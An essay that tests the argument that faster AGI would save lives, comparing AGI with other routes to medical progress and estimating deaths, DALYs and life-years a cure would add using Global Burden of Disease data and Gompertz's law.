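# How much of the medical case for rushing to AGI survives comparison with other ways of improving health

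## The claim that faster AI saves lives, and what it must be compared with

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders defend the effort on medical grounds. They argue that AGI would cure diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year, so fewer people would die if it came sooner. Other people, and some of the same leaders, worry that AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and that a superintelligence people could not control might kill everyone. How fast to go depends partly on how many lives speed would save. Death registers, drug trials and the record of past research all provide evidence about that number.

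### The argument

In its strongest form the medical case for haste has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every day a great many people die, most of them of disease and the effects of ageing.
2. Sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent, cure or reverse most of these conditions.
3. AGI would produce that medicine sooner than people would get it by other means.
4. If AGI comes later, the medicine comes later too.
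5. So each day of delay costs lives.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for writing about the dangers of AI, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He puts the toll of going without superintelligence at 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. That figure covers every cause, including accidents, murders and wars, so it is an upper limit on what medicine could prevent. But even if AGI prevented only one death in a hundred, a year's delay would still mean about 620,000 more deaths.

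The argument also does not need AGI to be safe. The AI-safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Other critics have compared building AGI to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The operation may kill the patient, but if it succeeds, it brings many years of better health.

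The comparison with surgery is fair in that doing nothing also leads to death, but it makes the case for operating look too strong. Bostrom's patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left, according to the figure he uses in his own calculations. A patient with 40 years left would ask harder questions about the operation, above all whether to have it now. Bostrom allows for this by including the chance that a more skilful surgeon will soon be available among the things the patient should weigh.

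### Who makes it

The executives who promise cures give more specific dates than Bostrom but are vaguer about their reasoning. Dario Amodei (2026), a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", a forecast that dates from his essay of two years earlier. He has personal reasons to care about timing. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

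Yet in the same essay, Amodei pleads for slowing down. He thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development faster than anyone can make it safe, and that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He restated this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to go slowly enough to steer. So the best-known advocate of AI's medical promise accepts all or most of the premises above and still does not want maximum speed.

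Amodei also has shares to sell. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that he told prospective investors in November that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timetable impossible. Anthropic's founders were more guarded in their letter to the same investors, writing of "potentially curing" such diseases. Amodei (2024) had acknowledged the difficulty in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". None of this makes the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who are not raising money on it.

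Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. He told Fortune (2026) that his company's mission was "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else", and disease is one of the first problems it hopes to solve. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports his view that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that designing a drug could take months or weeks instead of years. VentureBeat quotes a more tentative statement from the same interview, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease". At that time he expected AGI in five to ten years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), reports that by October 2026 he had cut this to two or three years, and that he believed the public would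 feel the benefits first in health.

Sam Altman of OpenAI comes closest to stating the trade outright. In October 2026 he said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). His hopes for medicine that month were modest. He hoped that AI would find a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years, and *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that testing and regulatory review would still lie ahead. By December he too said that the world will need limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, though he also predicted a cure for the common cold and called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

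### Three comparisons

A claim that AGI would save lives is incomplete without a stated alternative. People in this debate use three alternatives, and often switch between them: a world that never builds AGI, a world that builds it later, and a world that develops the same cures by other means.

The number of lives that faster AI would save depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, hypothetically, that a disease kills one million people a year, AGI arrives in 2030, and a cure reaches every patient by 2035, 20 years earlier than ordinary research would have delivered it. The early cure averts 20 million deaths from the disease compared with a world that never builds AGI, but only two million compared with a world that builds AGI two years later and has the cure in 2037. If a specialised drug-design program would have delivered the cure in 2036 regardless of AGI, the two-year delay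 causes only one million additional deaths, because patients wait one extra year instead of two. If that program would have delivered the cure by 2035, the delay causes no additional deaths. Using the 20 million figure for the deaths caused by a two-year delay therefore overstates them at least tenfold.

Bostrom first compares launching AGI at once with never launching it. He supposes that success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and finds that launching gives people a higher life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds about 97%. This does not support haste, because the calculation does not show whether launching in 2030 would be better than launching in 2045. Hardly anyone favours never building AGI, either. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

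**AGI now or later.** Waiting gives people time to make the system safer, but others die in the meantime. When Bostrom lets his decision-maker choose a launch date, he no longer always advises launching at once. He usually still would if the initial risk is low, but if it is higher he would wait, typically for less than ten years, and longer only if the risk starts very high and safety research moves slowly. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning hurry to the point where AGI is possible, then perhaps pause before putting it to full use.

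One of Bostrom's objections to pausing is that a pause governments present as brief might become a permanent ban. If that is a real possibility, a pause risks losing AGI's benefits altogether rather than only delaying them, and anyone who counts that risk against pausing has to say how likely it is. Bostrom lists it among many ways a pause could go wrong but gives no probability.

**AGI or another route to the same cure.** If other methods can provide much of the same medical benefit, fewer people die because of a delay in AGI. Bostrom accepts this principle and gives an example. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, humanity could wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring at today's risk. Five years at the present risk plus 45 years at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years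 at the present risk.

He doubts that systems just short of AGI will produce such a breakthrough soon, since new treatments must go through long trials and then reach patients around the world. His doubt is reasonable, but trials and distribution would also delay AGI's discoveries, unless AGI found a way to speed up those steps.

Investors are already funding specialised AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or reading mammograms. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that Hassabis also heads, raised $5 billion for it in November. By then the company had promising laboratory results and was still working towards its first trials in people. If one of its drugs works, the patients it helps will not have needed AGI. But the company combines its specialised models with AI agents that reason about biology, so a slowdown in general-purpose AI might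 slow that part of the work.

This comparison is easy to miss because writers use terms such as "AI" and "AGI" loosely. Amodei forecasts what "AI" will cure. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Bostrom declines to define AGI or superintelligence exactly, because his reasoning does not require a precise definition. But the definitions matter when estimating how many lives would be saved by hurrying, since a cure from a specialised model, or from a general model that already exists, is no reason to hurry towards a stronger one.

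The last two comparisons are therefore the ones that test the case for haste, and they must be made together. AGI should be compared with a baseline, which is the health people would have if AGI came later or never, including all progress made by other means. AGI deserves credit only for what it adds to that baseline, and the harm from a delay is limited to the part of that addition that arrives late. Pass-through is the share of a delay in AI development that becomes a delay in medical benefit. Premise 4, in its simplest form, assumes that this share is 100%, but it could be lower. If hospitals and drug regulators used an extra year before AGI to expand their capacity for trials, cures might arrive only six months later.

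### Counting lives and years

Saving a life means postponing a death, since everyone whom medicine saves later dies of something else. The benefit depends heavily on the length of the delay. Saving a three-year-old from malaria may add 70 years of life, while saving a 90-year-old from cancer may add three, because other diseases, known as competing causes, would soon kill that person anyway. A daily toll of 170,000 counts both deaths equally.

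Health statisticians address this with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Dying ten years early accounts for ten DALYs, and living for ten years with an illness that reduces a person's health by a fifth accounts for two. The unit also captures conditions such as depression and back pain, which cause many years of ill health but appear on few death certificates.

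The death rate, written as *h* in formulas, is the chance that a person, or the average member of a group, dies within a year. Sixty-two million deaths a year in a world of roughly 8.2 billion people is an average of about 0.75%. Bostrom gives a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. He gets 1,400 years of life by assuming the rate stays at that level permanently. That would require rejuvenation, treatment that reverses ageing itself, so that death rates stop rising with age. Premise 2 thus doesn't distinguish between two very different hopes, curing diseases and rejuvenation. Curing diseases one at a time leaves the patient ageing and exposed to the next disease, and only rejuvenation would yield lives of many centuries.

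Finally, the answer depends on whose lives count. The existing-people (or person-affecting) view counts only effects on people already alive. The impersonal view also counts the people who would live in the future if humanity survives. Most of those who would die waiting for a cure are alive now, so the medical harm from a short delay looks about the same on both views. Extinction is a much greater loss on the impersonal view because it includes every later generation. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts the existing-people view and leaves the other for future work. He notes that his 2003 paper, which took the impersonal view, reached a very different result, that even very long delays can be right in theory if they make human extinction less likely.

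### The order of the assessment

What other methods can deliver must be subtracted from the total before AGI gets any credit, and only the remainder can be weighed against the risk of catastrophe. The counts of death and illness come from records, but the estimates of what AGI would add are forecasts, and any error in them affects every later calculation.

| Step | Quantity it supplies |
|---|---|
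| Count the burden of disease by cause and age | Deaths and DALYs per year that medicine might prevent |
| Work out what happens to people after a cure | Years of life gained per postponed death, allowing for competing causes |
| Estimate what existing treatments and conventional research can do | The first part of the baseline |
| Do the same for genetics | A further part of the baseline |
| Do the same for specialised AI and today's general models | The rest of the baseline |
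| Estimate how far AGI would speed up medicine | The number of years by which each cure arrives earlier than in the baseline |
| Apply the pass-through | Lives and years of life lost per year of delay |
| Compare that loss with the danger | The break-even risk: the added probability of human extinction at which the expected loss equals the expected medical gain |
| Repeat the sum for different ages, illnesses and incomes | The spread of gains and losses between groups |
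| Weigh the cost of waiting against the safety it buys | The pace of development that the medical case can justify |

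## Deaths and lost healthy years by cause and age

An estimated 60.04 million people died in 2023 (95% uncertainty interval 59.0 to 61.2 million), or about 164,500 a day. The estimate comes from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025), published in *The Lancet* in October 2025. The paper is part of the latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which the University of Washington coordinates with some 14,000 collaborators.

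About 8.1 billion people were alive that year, so the crude death rate (deaths divided by population) was 0.74%. The study also gives an age-standardised rate of 0.70%, which assumes a fixed mix of ages so that researchers can compare countries and decades fairly. The crude rate is the right one for counting how many people die while a cure is delayed.

Bostrom's toll of 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, is slightly higher. Part of the gap comes from the difference in dates, because annual deaths rose by an average of about 400,000 a year between 2000 and 2023 as the population grew and aged. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be a little over 61 million. A difference of one or two per cent hardly matters to the argument about AGI.

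Other agencies' estimates are similar. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* puts global life expectancy in 2023 at 73.2 years, while the GBD estimate is 73.8. The World Health Organization attributed 9.1 million deaths to ischaemic heart disease (blocked arteries of the heart) in 2021, and the GBD estimate for 2023 is 8.9 million.

### Causes of death

The next table divides the 60 million deaths by cause. Its second column of figures gives years of life lost, the part of the DALY total that comes from early death. Each death adds the years the person would still have had under a standard life expectancy, which is based on the lowest death rate that any country achieves at each age. A newborn's death adds about 90 years. The typical ages are approximate because they are inferred from the years lost per death.

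| Cause, 2023 | Deaths (millions) | Years of life lost (millions) | Years lost per death | Typical age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 19.2 | 396 | 21 | Early 70s |
| Cancer | 10.6 | 267 | 25 | Late 60s |
| Infections and maternal conditions | 8.4 | 394 | 47 | Varies widely |
| Injuries | 4.9 | 221 | 45 | Mid to late 40s |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 4.2 | 79 | 19 | Mid-70s |
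| Diabetes and kidney disease | 3.5 | 82 | 23 | About 70 |
| Dementia | 2.2 | 28 | 12 | Early to mid-80s |
| Newborn disorders | 1.6 | 146 | 90 | First weeks of life |
| Mental disorders | 0.0002 | 0.01 | – | – |
| All other causes | 5.5 | 196 | 36 | Varies widely |
| **All causes** | **60.0** | **1,809** | **30** | **63 (mean)** |

Cardiovascular disease causes almost a third of all deaths, and cancer more than a sixth. AI executives most often promise to cure these diseases, which deserve the attention if judged by deaths. But infections cause about as many lost years of life as cardiovascular disease, although they kill fewer than half as many people. Newborn disorders also cause more lost years than diabetes and kidney disease, chronic respiratory disease or dementia. Road crashes kill 1.3 million people a year, compared with 2.2 million for dementia, but account for 67 million lost years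 of life, compared with 28 million for dementia.

The leading cause of years of life lost depends on whether the comparison uses totals or age-standardised rates. The collaborators describe newborn disorders as the leading cause, which is true of the age-standardised rates. Ischaemic heart disease has the higher total, at 183 million years compared with 146 million for newborn disorders.

Whether the world's health appears to be improving also depends on the measure. Between 2000 and 2023, the number of deaths rose by 18% while the years of life lost fell by 12%, because fewer children died and more people lived long enough to die of the diseases of old age. The daily death toll will keep rising through decades of medical progress.

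### Illness that does not kill

Years of life lost don't include ill health during life. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) adds this by multiplying the estimated number of people with each condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Together, the two parts came to 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in 2023, or about 7.7 million a day.

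| Cause, 2023 | Lost to early death (million years) | Lost to illness and disability (million years) | Total DALYs (millions) | Share from disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 183 | 10 | 193 | 5% |
| Stroke | 140 | 17 | 157 | 11% |
| Diabetes | 46 | 44 | 90 | 49% |
| All non-communicable diseases | 1,035 | 765 | 1,800 | 43% |
| Infections, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 553 | 128 | 681 | 19% |
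| Injuries | 221 | about 100 | about 320 | about 30% |
| **All causes** | **1,809** | **about 990** | **2,800** | **35%** |

So more than a third of the burden does not appear in death counts. Diabetes, for example, kills 2.0 million people a year, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking and polluted air often cause, kills 3.4 million. But people live for decades with diabetes and the damage it does to their eyes, nerves and feet, so it ranks third among non-communicable diseases in DALYs, behind heart disease and stroke.

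Mental illness is the extreme case of a cause that takes many healthy years but is assigned few deaths. The causes-of-death estimates attribute only about 200 deaths a year to mental disorders, all from eating disorders. The 767,000 suicides count as injuries, and the 344,000 deaths from alcohol and drug disorders fall in a separate category. Yet the GBD round for 2019 put mental disorders at about 125 million DALYs, more than diabetes accounts for now. The figure has probably risen since. Hay and colleagues find that between 2010 and 2023 the age-standardised DALY rate rose by 63% for anxiety disorders and 26% for depressive disorders, though some of that rise may reflect greater willingness to report symptoms.

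Counting illness as well as death strengthens the medical case for haste. A good treatment for depression, for example, would barely change the daily death toll that Bostrom cites, but it would be among the most valuable things a new technology could produce.

### Ages at death

The mean age at death in 2023 was 63.4 years, up from 46.8 in 1990. That mean combines deaths in infancy with a much larger number in old age, so it describes few people.

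| Age at death, 2023 | Deaths (millions) | Share of deaths | Years of life lost (millions) | Share of years lost | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 4.8 | 8% | 430 | 24% | 90 |
| 5–49 | 8.7 | 14% | 500 | 28% | 57 |
| 50–69 | 14.5 | 24% | 440 | 24% | 30 |
| 70 and over | 32 | 53% | 430 | 24% | 13 |

These are rounded estimates. The first row is the death rate before age five, 36.3 per 1,000 live births, multiplied by about 132 million births. The other rows split the remaining deaths in a way that fits the published mean age at death, total years of life lost, and number of deaths between ages 5 and 14 (872,000). The adult rows could be too high or too low by about a million deaths.

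An error of that size would not change the main pattern. People over 70 account for more than half of all deaths but only about a quarter of the years lost. Children under five account for one death in twelve and also about a quarter of the years lost. Preventing every death under five would therefore avert about as many lost years as preventing every death after 70, although the latter would postpone nearly seven times as many deaths.

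Where people live affects the age at which a given disease kills them. Women who die of ischaemic heart disease are 88 on average in Switzerland and 61 in South Sudan. The gap is partly due to South Sudan having far fewer old people, but death rates also differ. If global death rates applied to each country's own population, the average age would be seven years higher in South Sudan and nearly seven years lower in Switzerland. For chronic kidney disease, the average ages among women are 89 in Spain and 46 in Angola. A single global average leaves out these differences, which affect who would gain most from a cure.

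### How researchers arrive at the figures

There is no complete count of the world's deaths. In countries with good registration, a doctor certifies the cause of each death and a government office records it. Many poorer countries register only some deaths, so researchers there rely on surveys of women about all the children they have borne, and on verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives about a dead person's symptoms, used to infer the cause.

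The records then need cleaning, because doctors often write down something that cannot be the underlying cause, such as heart failure, or something too vague to use. GBD researchers call these entries garbage codes and use statistical rules to reassign them to more likely causes. They discard a source if more than half its deaths carry serious garbage codes, or if it covers fewer than half the deaths in its area. For most causes, they then run many statistical models, test how well each predicts data that wasn't used to build it, and combine the results. They can therefore publish estimates for every country, age group and year, including for places with no cause-of-death data.

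The precision of the figures varies greatly. The world total is accurate to within about 2%, according to its uncertainty interval. Estimates for cancer and heart disease are less certain, but still good enough for any argument about AGI. The central estimate for dementia is 2.2 million deaths, with an interval from 0.5 million to 5.4 million. Doctors disagree about when dementia is the cause of a death and when it merely accompanies pneumonia or a stroke. Estimates of the benefit of curing Alzheimer's disease therefore carry this tenfold uncertainty, in addition to any that comes from assumptions about AI.

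The age pattern of deaths is least reliable in Africa. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) used a revised method and new survey data. Its estimates of death rates at ages 5 to 14 in sub-Saharan Africa were 87% higher, on average, than those in the previous GBD round. Its estimates for women aged 15 to 29 were 61% higher, and those for people over 50 were 13% lower. The two rounds barely differed in countries with good death registration. UNICEF, using much of the same evidence, estimates 803,000 deaths worldwide at ages 5 to 14, 8% below the GBD figure.

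The estimates for the most recent years are also based on the least data. At the time of the analysis, 118 countries and territories had supplied registration data for 2021, but only 81 had for 2023. Later rounds will revise the 2023 figures, along with the rest of the series back to its start.

DALYs are less certain than death counts because they rely on disability weights, which are judgements. Researchers derive the weights from surveys in which members of the public read short descriptions of two people and choose the healthier one. Many respondents have never had the conditions described. When one person has several illnesses, the study multiplies the fractions of health that each illness leaves. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore give a combined loss of 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, instead of the 0.5 given by addition. This method prevents anyone's total loss from exceeding that of a dead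 person, but it assumes that illnesses do not make each other worse. The interval for total DALYs, 2.57 to 3.08 billion, is therefore proportionally much wider than the interval for deaths, and it does not cover doubts about whether the weights measure the right thing.

### Two common errors

The first error is to treat every death as one that medicine could prevent. Injuries caused 4.9 million of the 60 million deaths, and removing them leaves 55.2 million, or 151,000 a day. This correction is crude because better medicine would prevent some injuries too. Stronger bones or steadier balance would have saved some of the 857,000 people who die from falls, many of whom are old and frail, and effective treatment for depression would prevent some suicides. But about two million people a year die from road crashes, murder, war and natural disasters, where medicine can help only after people are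 injured.

Some deaths from disease are also poor evidence that we need new medical knowledge. Malnutrition and other nutritional deficiencies, which food can remedy, killed 289,000 people in 2023. Tuberculosis killed a million, though antibiotics cure most cases, so existing treatments could prevent many of those deaths. Hay and colleagues attribute 1.27 billion DALYs, or 45% of the total, to 88 risk factors that people or governments could in principle change, such as high blood pressure, dirty air and smoking. We don't necessarily know how to eliminate these risks. High blood pressure alone accounts for 8.4% of all DALYs, although cheap drugs for it have existed for decades. AGI might well help with such problems, for example by finding a drug that people need to take only once a year. But in many cases the obstacle is money, habit or politics, which another drug would not remove.

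The second error is to assume that a death at 88 loses as many years as a death at 2. By the GBD standard, the toddler loses about 88 years and the 88-year-old fewer than ten. Even that may overstate the years gained by curing the older person's disease, because the standard is based on the survival rates of the world's healthiest populations and doesn't account for the other causes of death that person faces.

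The second error would stop being an error only if rejuvenation were close. The GBD standard assumes that people keep ageing, so nobody has much more than 90 years to lose. An 88-year-old who died a week before rejuvenation arrived would lose nearly as many years as a two-year-old, and the number of deaths would then be a better guide than years of life lost. But someone who promises only cures for heart disease and cancer cannot count each of the 32 million deaths after 70 as the loss of a whole lifetime.

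## How many years of life a cure would add

Demographers estimate the gain from a cure by deleting a cause of death from a life table. A life table starts with an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns and applies today's death rates to them, year by year, until all have died. Their average age at death is the life expectancy. For a cancer cure, demographers subtract cancer deaths from the death rate at every age, keep the death rates from other causes the same, and recalculate life expectancy. The people who would have died of cancer now live longer, but can still die of heart disease, stroke or any other cause.

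A cure usually adds fewer years of life than people expect. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, noted that cancer caused nearly 18% of American deaths, about 350,000 a year. Yet removing cancer from the 1964 life table for American men raised their life expectancy by only 2.265 years, or 3%.

Keyfitz described a puzzle he called the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. A cure for cancer would seem to cut deaths by 18%, but it would also seem to make no difference in the end, since everyone dies of something. Both are right, but over different periods. Keyfitz calculated that if doctors saved 30,000 people from cancer in one month, only about 24 of them would die of something else before the month ended. So at first, nearly every cure means one fewer death. Decades later, as the survivors age, other diseases kill many of them and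 the number of deaths climbs back up.

The benefit therefore depends on how long cured people go on to live, which depends mostly on their age. In Agincourt, a rural district of South Africa, HIV and tuberculosis were killing large numbers of young adults in the 2000s. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* estimates that eliminating the two diseases in 2004–2007 would have added 10 years to the life expectancy of 15-year-old boys and 14.7 years to that of girls. By 2017–2018, when far fewer people were dying of them, the gain would have been about three years.

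### Gompertz's law

For diseases of later life, a short formula gives nearly the same answer as a full life table. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. In modern populations they double about every eight years, so a 70-year-old is roughly twice as likely to die within the year as a 62-year-old. The death rate at age *x* is then

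*h*(*x*) = *a* · e^(*bx*), where *b* = ln 2 / 8 ≈ 0.087.

Suppose a cure removes a share *s* of deaths at every adult age. The new death rate is (1 − *s*) times the old one, which is the rate that used to apply to somebody slightly younger. The age difference is also, very nearly, the number of years the cure adds to a young adult's life expectancy:

years added ≈ −ln(1 − *s*) / *b*.

The risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, so halving all death rates would give everyone the risk of a person eight years younger and add eight years of life.

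| Share of adult deaths removed | Rough equivalent | Years added to life expectancy | Years added per postponed death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | A cure for cancer | 2.1 | 13 |
| One third | A cure for cardiovascular disease | 4.7 | 14 |
| One half | Both cures | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | Cures for nearly everything | 27 | 30 |

The last two columns differ because life expectancy averages the gain over everybody. Five people in six would never have died of cancer and gain nothing from the cure, while the sixth gains about 13 years. The gain per postponed death is the right figure for counting what people lose while they wait for a cure. It is well below the Global Burden of Disease study's averages of 25 years lost per cancer death and 21 per cardiovascular death. Accounting for the other causes people would die of removes about half of those years for cancer and a third for cardiovascular disease.

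Thirteen years is probably somewhat low for cancer, because the formula assumes that the disease causes the same share of deaths at every age. According to Keyfitz, cancer in the United States strikes about ten years earlier than heart disease. The formula also estimates the gain for a young adult. An 80-year-old with a 5% annual risk of dying would gain only about one year of life expectancy from a cure for cancer, instead of two.

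Cures add more years in combination. According to the formula, the gains from curing cancer alone and cardiovascular disease alone sum to 6.8 years, but curing both adds eight, because fewer of the people saved from one disease go on to die of the other. Eliminating the causes of 90% of deaths, rather than the half due to these two diseases, adds another 19 years. This favours the advocates of AGI, who expect it to cure many diseases at about the same time, but the total gain of 27 years is still far short of centuries.

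### Comparison with published results

The formula agrees well with full life tables. For cancer, which accounts for 18% of deaths, it gives 2.3 years, almost exactly what Keyfitz found for American men. The close match is partly luck, because the 18% share and the life table come from different years. The official report *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* puts an American's lifetime chance of dying of heart disease at 31% and the gain from eliminating it at almost four years, compared with 4.3 years from the formula.

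For cancer, the chance in the same tables is 22%, so the formula gives 2.9 years. S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, told PRB, a population research organisation, that wiping out cancer would add 3.5 years to American life expectancy. His figure is higher, as one would expect for a disease that kills relatively early. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* reports similar gains for Japan in 1995, 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

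Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (*In search of Methuselah*, 1990) estimated that death rates would have to fall by 55% at every age for Americans to live to 85 on average. Life expectancy was then about 75, and by the formula a 55% cut adds 9.2 years. They also estimated that cures for the major degenerative diseases would lower mortality by 75%, which by the formula adds 16 years. Their well-known view that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85 was therefore partly a judgement that medicine would not come close to complete cures.

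The method can overstate the gain from a cure because it treats causes of death as independent, whereas people who get cancer are often more prone to other illnesses. For this reason Keyfitz regarded his results as upper limits. But the method understates the effect of very large cuts in death rates, which would let many people reach extreme old age, when death rates seem to stop doubling. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they level off between ages 105 and 110, at about a 50% chance of dying each year.

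### Where 1,400 years comes from

If the death rate stays at *h* for life, instead of doubling every eight years, life expectancy is 1/*h*. Bostrom sets *h* at 0.07% a year, the rate for a healthy young adult, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years. Half of such a population would still be alive after 990 years. As *h* rises across his range of 0.05% to 0.08%, life expectancy falls from 2,000 years to 1,250.

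Curing diseases one by one could hardly produce this. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year, and lowering that to 0.07% means preventing about 99% of deaths at that age. At 110 it means preventing 99.9%. Doctors would have to cure every common disease and the frailty that makes a fall or a bout of flu fatal, which amounts to making an old body young again. Bostrom assumes rejuvenation for his main figure, but he also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself goes untreated. By the Gompertz formula, even that requires preventing 82% of adult deaths.

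Unlike cures, treatments that slow ageing change how fast the death rate doubles. A 30-year-old whose death rate is 0.066% a year and doubles every eight years will live to about 80 on average. The next table shows what happens if the rate starts to double more slowly.

| Death rate doubles every | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| 8 years (roughly today's pace) | 80 |
| 10 years | 90 |
| 16 years | 115 |
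| Never | About 1,500 |

Slowing ageing by a fifth, so that the death rate doubles every ten years, adds slightly more life than preventing half of all deaths. Ageing at half speed gives an average lifespan of only 115 years. Nearly all of the 1,400 years depends on stopping ageing completely at a young age. A 70-year-old whose ageing stopped today would still have a death rate of about 2% a year and could expect to live another 50 years. To expect 1,400 years, that person would need a treatment that reversed almost half a century of ageing.

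Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who campaigns for research on ageing, argues in *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) that people who are still fairly young could get round this even if early treatments were not very good. Each treatment would only need to keep them alive until a better one arrived. Under Gompertz's law, a person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age, so to hold it steady, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year. In Japan, the leader in old-age survival in the late twentieth century, death rates fell by only about 3% a year for women in their eighties and 2% for women in their nineties, according to *Biodemographic Trajectories of Longevity* (1998). De Grey's hope requires nearly three times the faster of those rates, sustained for as long as people want to go on living.

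### What slower ageing would be worth

*All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) estimates what Americans would pay for longer or healthier lives. It starts from the value of a statistical life, a measure government agencies use to evaluate policies, based on what people would pay to lower their risk of dying. The paper sets this value at $11.5 million for the average American aged 25 to 65. It estimates that slowing ageing enough to raise life expectancy by one year would be worth $38 trillion, and by ten years $367 trillion. These are lump sums that cover people's remaining lives. A later study of several countries, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* (Scott, Ashwin and colleagues), puts the benefit of one extra year at 4% to 5% of national income annually.

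Comparing kinds of treatment is more informative than the totals. Ellison and his co-authors named their cases after fictional characters. In the Struldbrugg case, named after the people in *Gulliver's Travels* who live longer but go on deteriorating, a 40-year-old would pay about $199,000 for the first extra year of life. In the Peter Pan case, people age more slowly, so the extra year comes with better health in the years around it and is worth $334,000. By the thirtieth extra year, the value has dropped to $74,000 in the Struldbrugg case and $190,000 in the Peter Pan case. Cures that don't slow ageing are closer to the Struldbrugg case, but they are worth more than it suggests because a cured patient is also spared the disease.

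One of the three, David Sinclair of Harvard, co-founded a company that is trying to reverse ageing, so he has a stake in the conclusion. The dollar totals also depend heavily on the price put on a life. But the ranking follows from two fairly safe premises, that people prefer healthy years to sick ones and that an ageing body develops several diseases at once.

### Whether life expectancy is approaching a limit

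Olshansky returned to the question in a 2024 paper whose title calls radical life extension "implausible" in this century. He and his co-authors examined the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. According to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary from his university, UIC, average life expectancy in the longest-living populations had risen by only six and a half years since 1990. At recent death rates, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys in the places studied would reach 100.

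A larger forecasting study supports him. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) describes how researchers led by José Andrade used six methods to forecast the life expectancy of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For the later generations, the forecast gain is only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, and the researchers expect none of them to live to 100 on average. The main reason for the slowdown is that earlier medicine saved many infants, who had a lifetime ahead of them, and so few children now die that this gain can't be repeated.

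Gompertz's law predicts such a slowdown, and Keyfitz had already measured it. Lowering every death rate by 1% would have raised American men's life expectancy by 0.33% in 1930 but by only 0.21% in 1964, because the remaining causes of death had become concentrated in old age.

Some of the 2024 paper's numbers are harder to accept. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io, reports the paper's estimate that adding one year of life expectancy would take a 9.5% fall in death rates for men, starting from 82 years, and a 20.3% fall for women, starting from 88. The men's figure is close to the 8% that the formula gives. The women's figure would make sense only if their death rates doubled with about every three years of age, which is far faster than they do.

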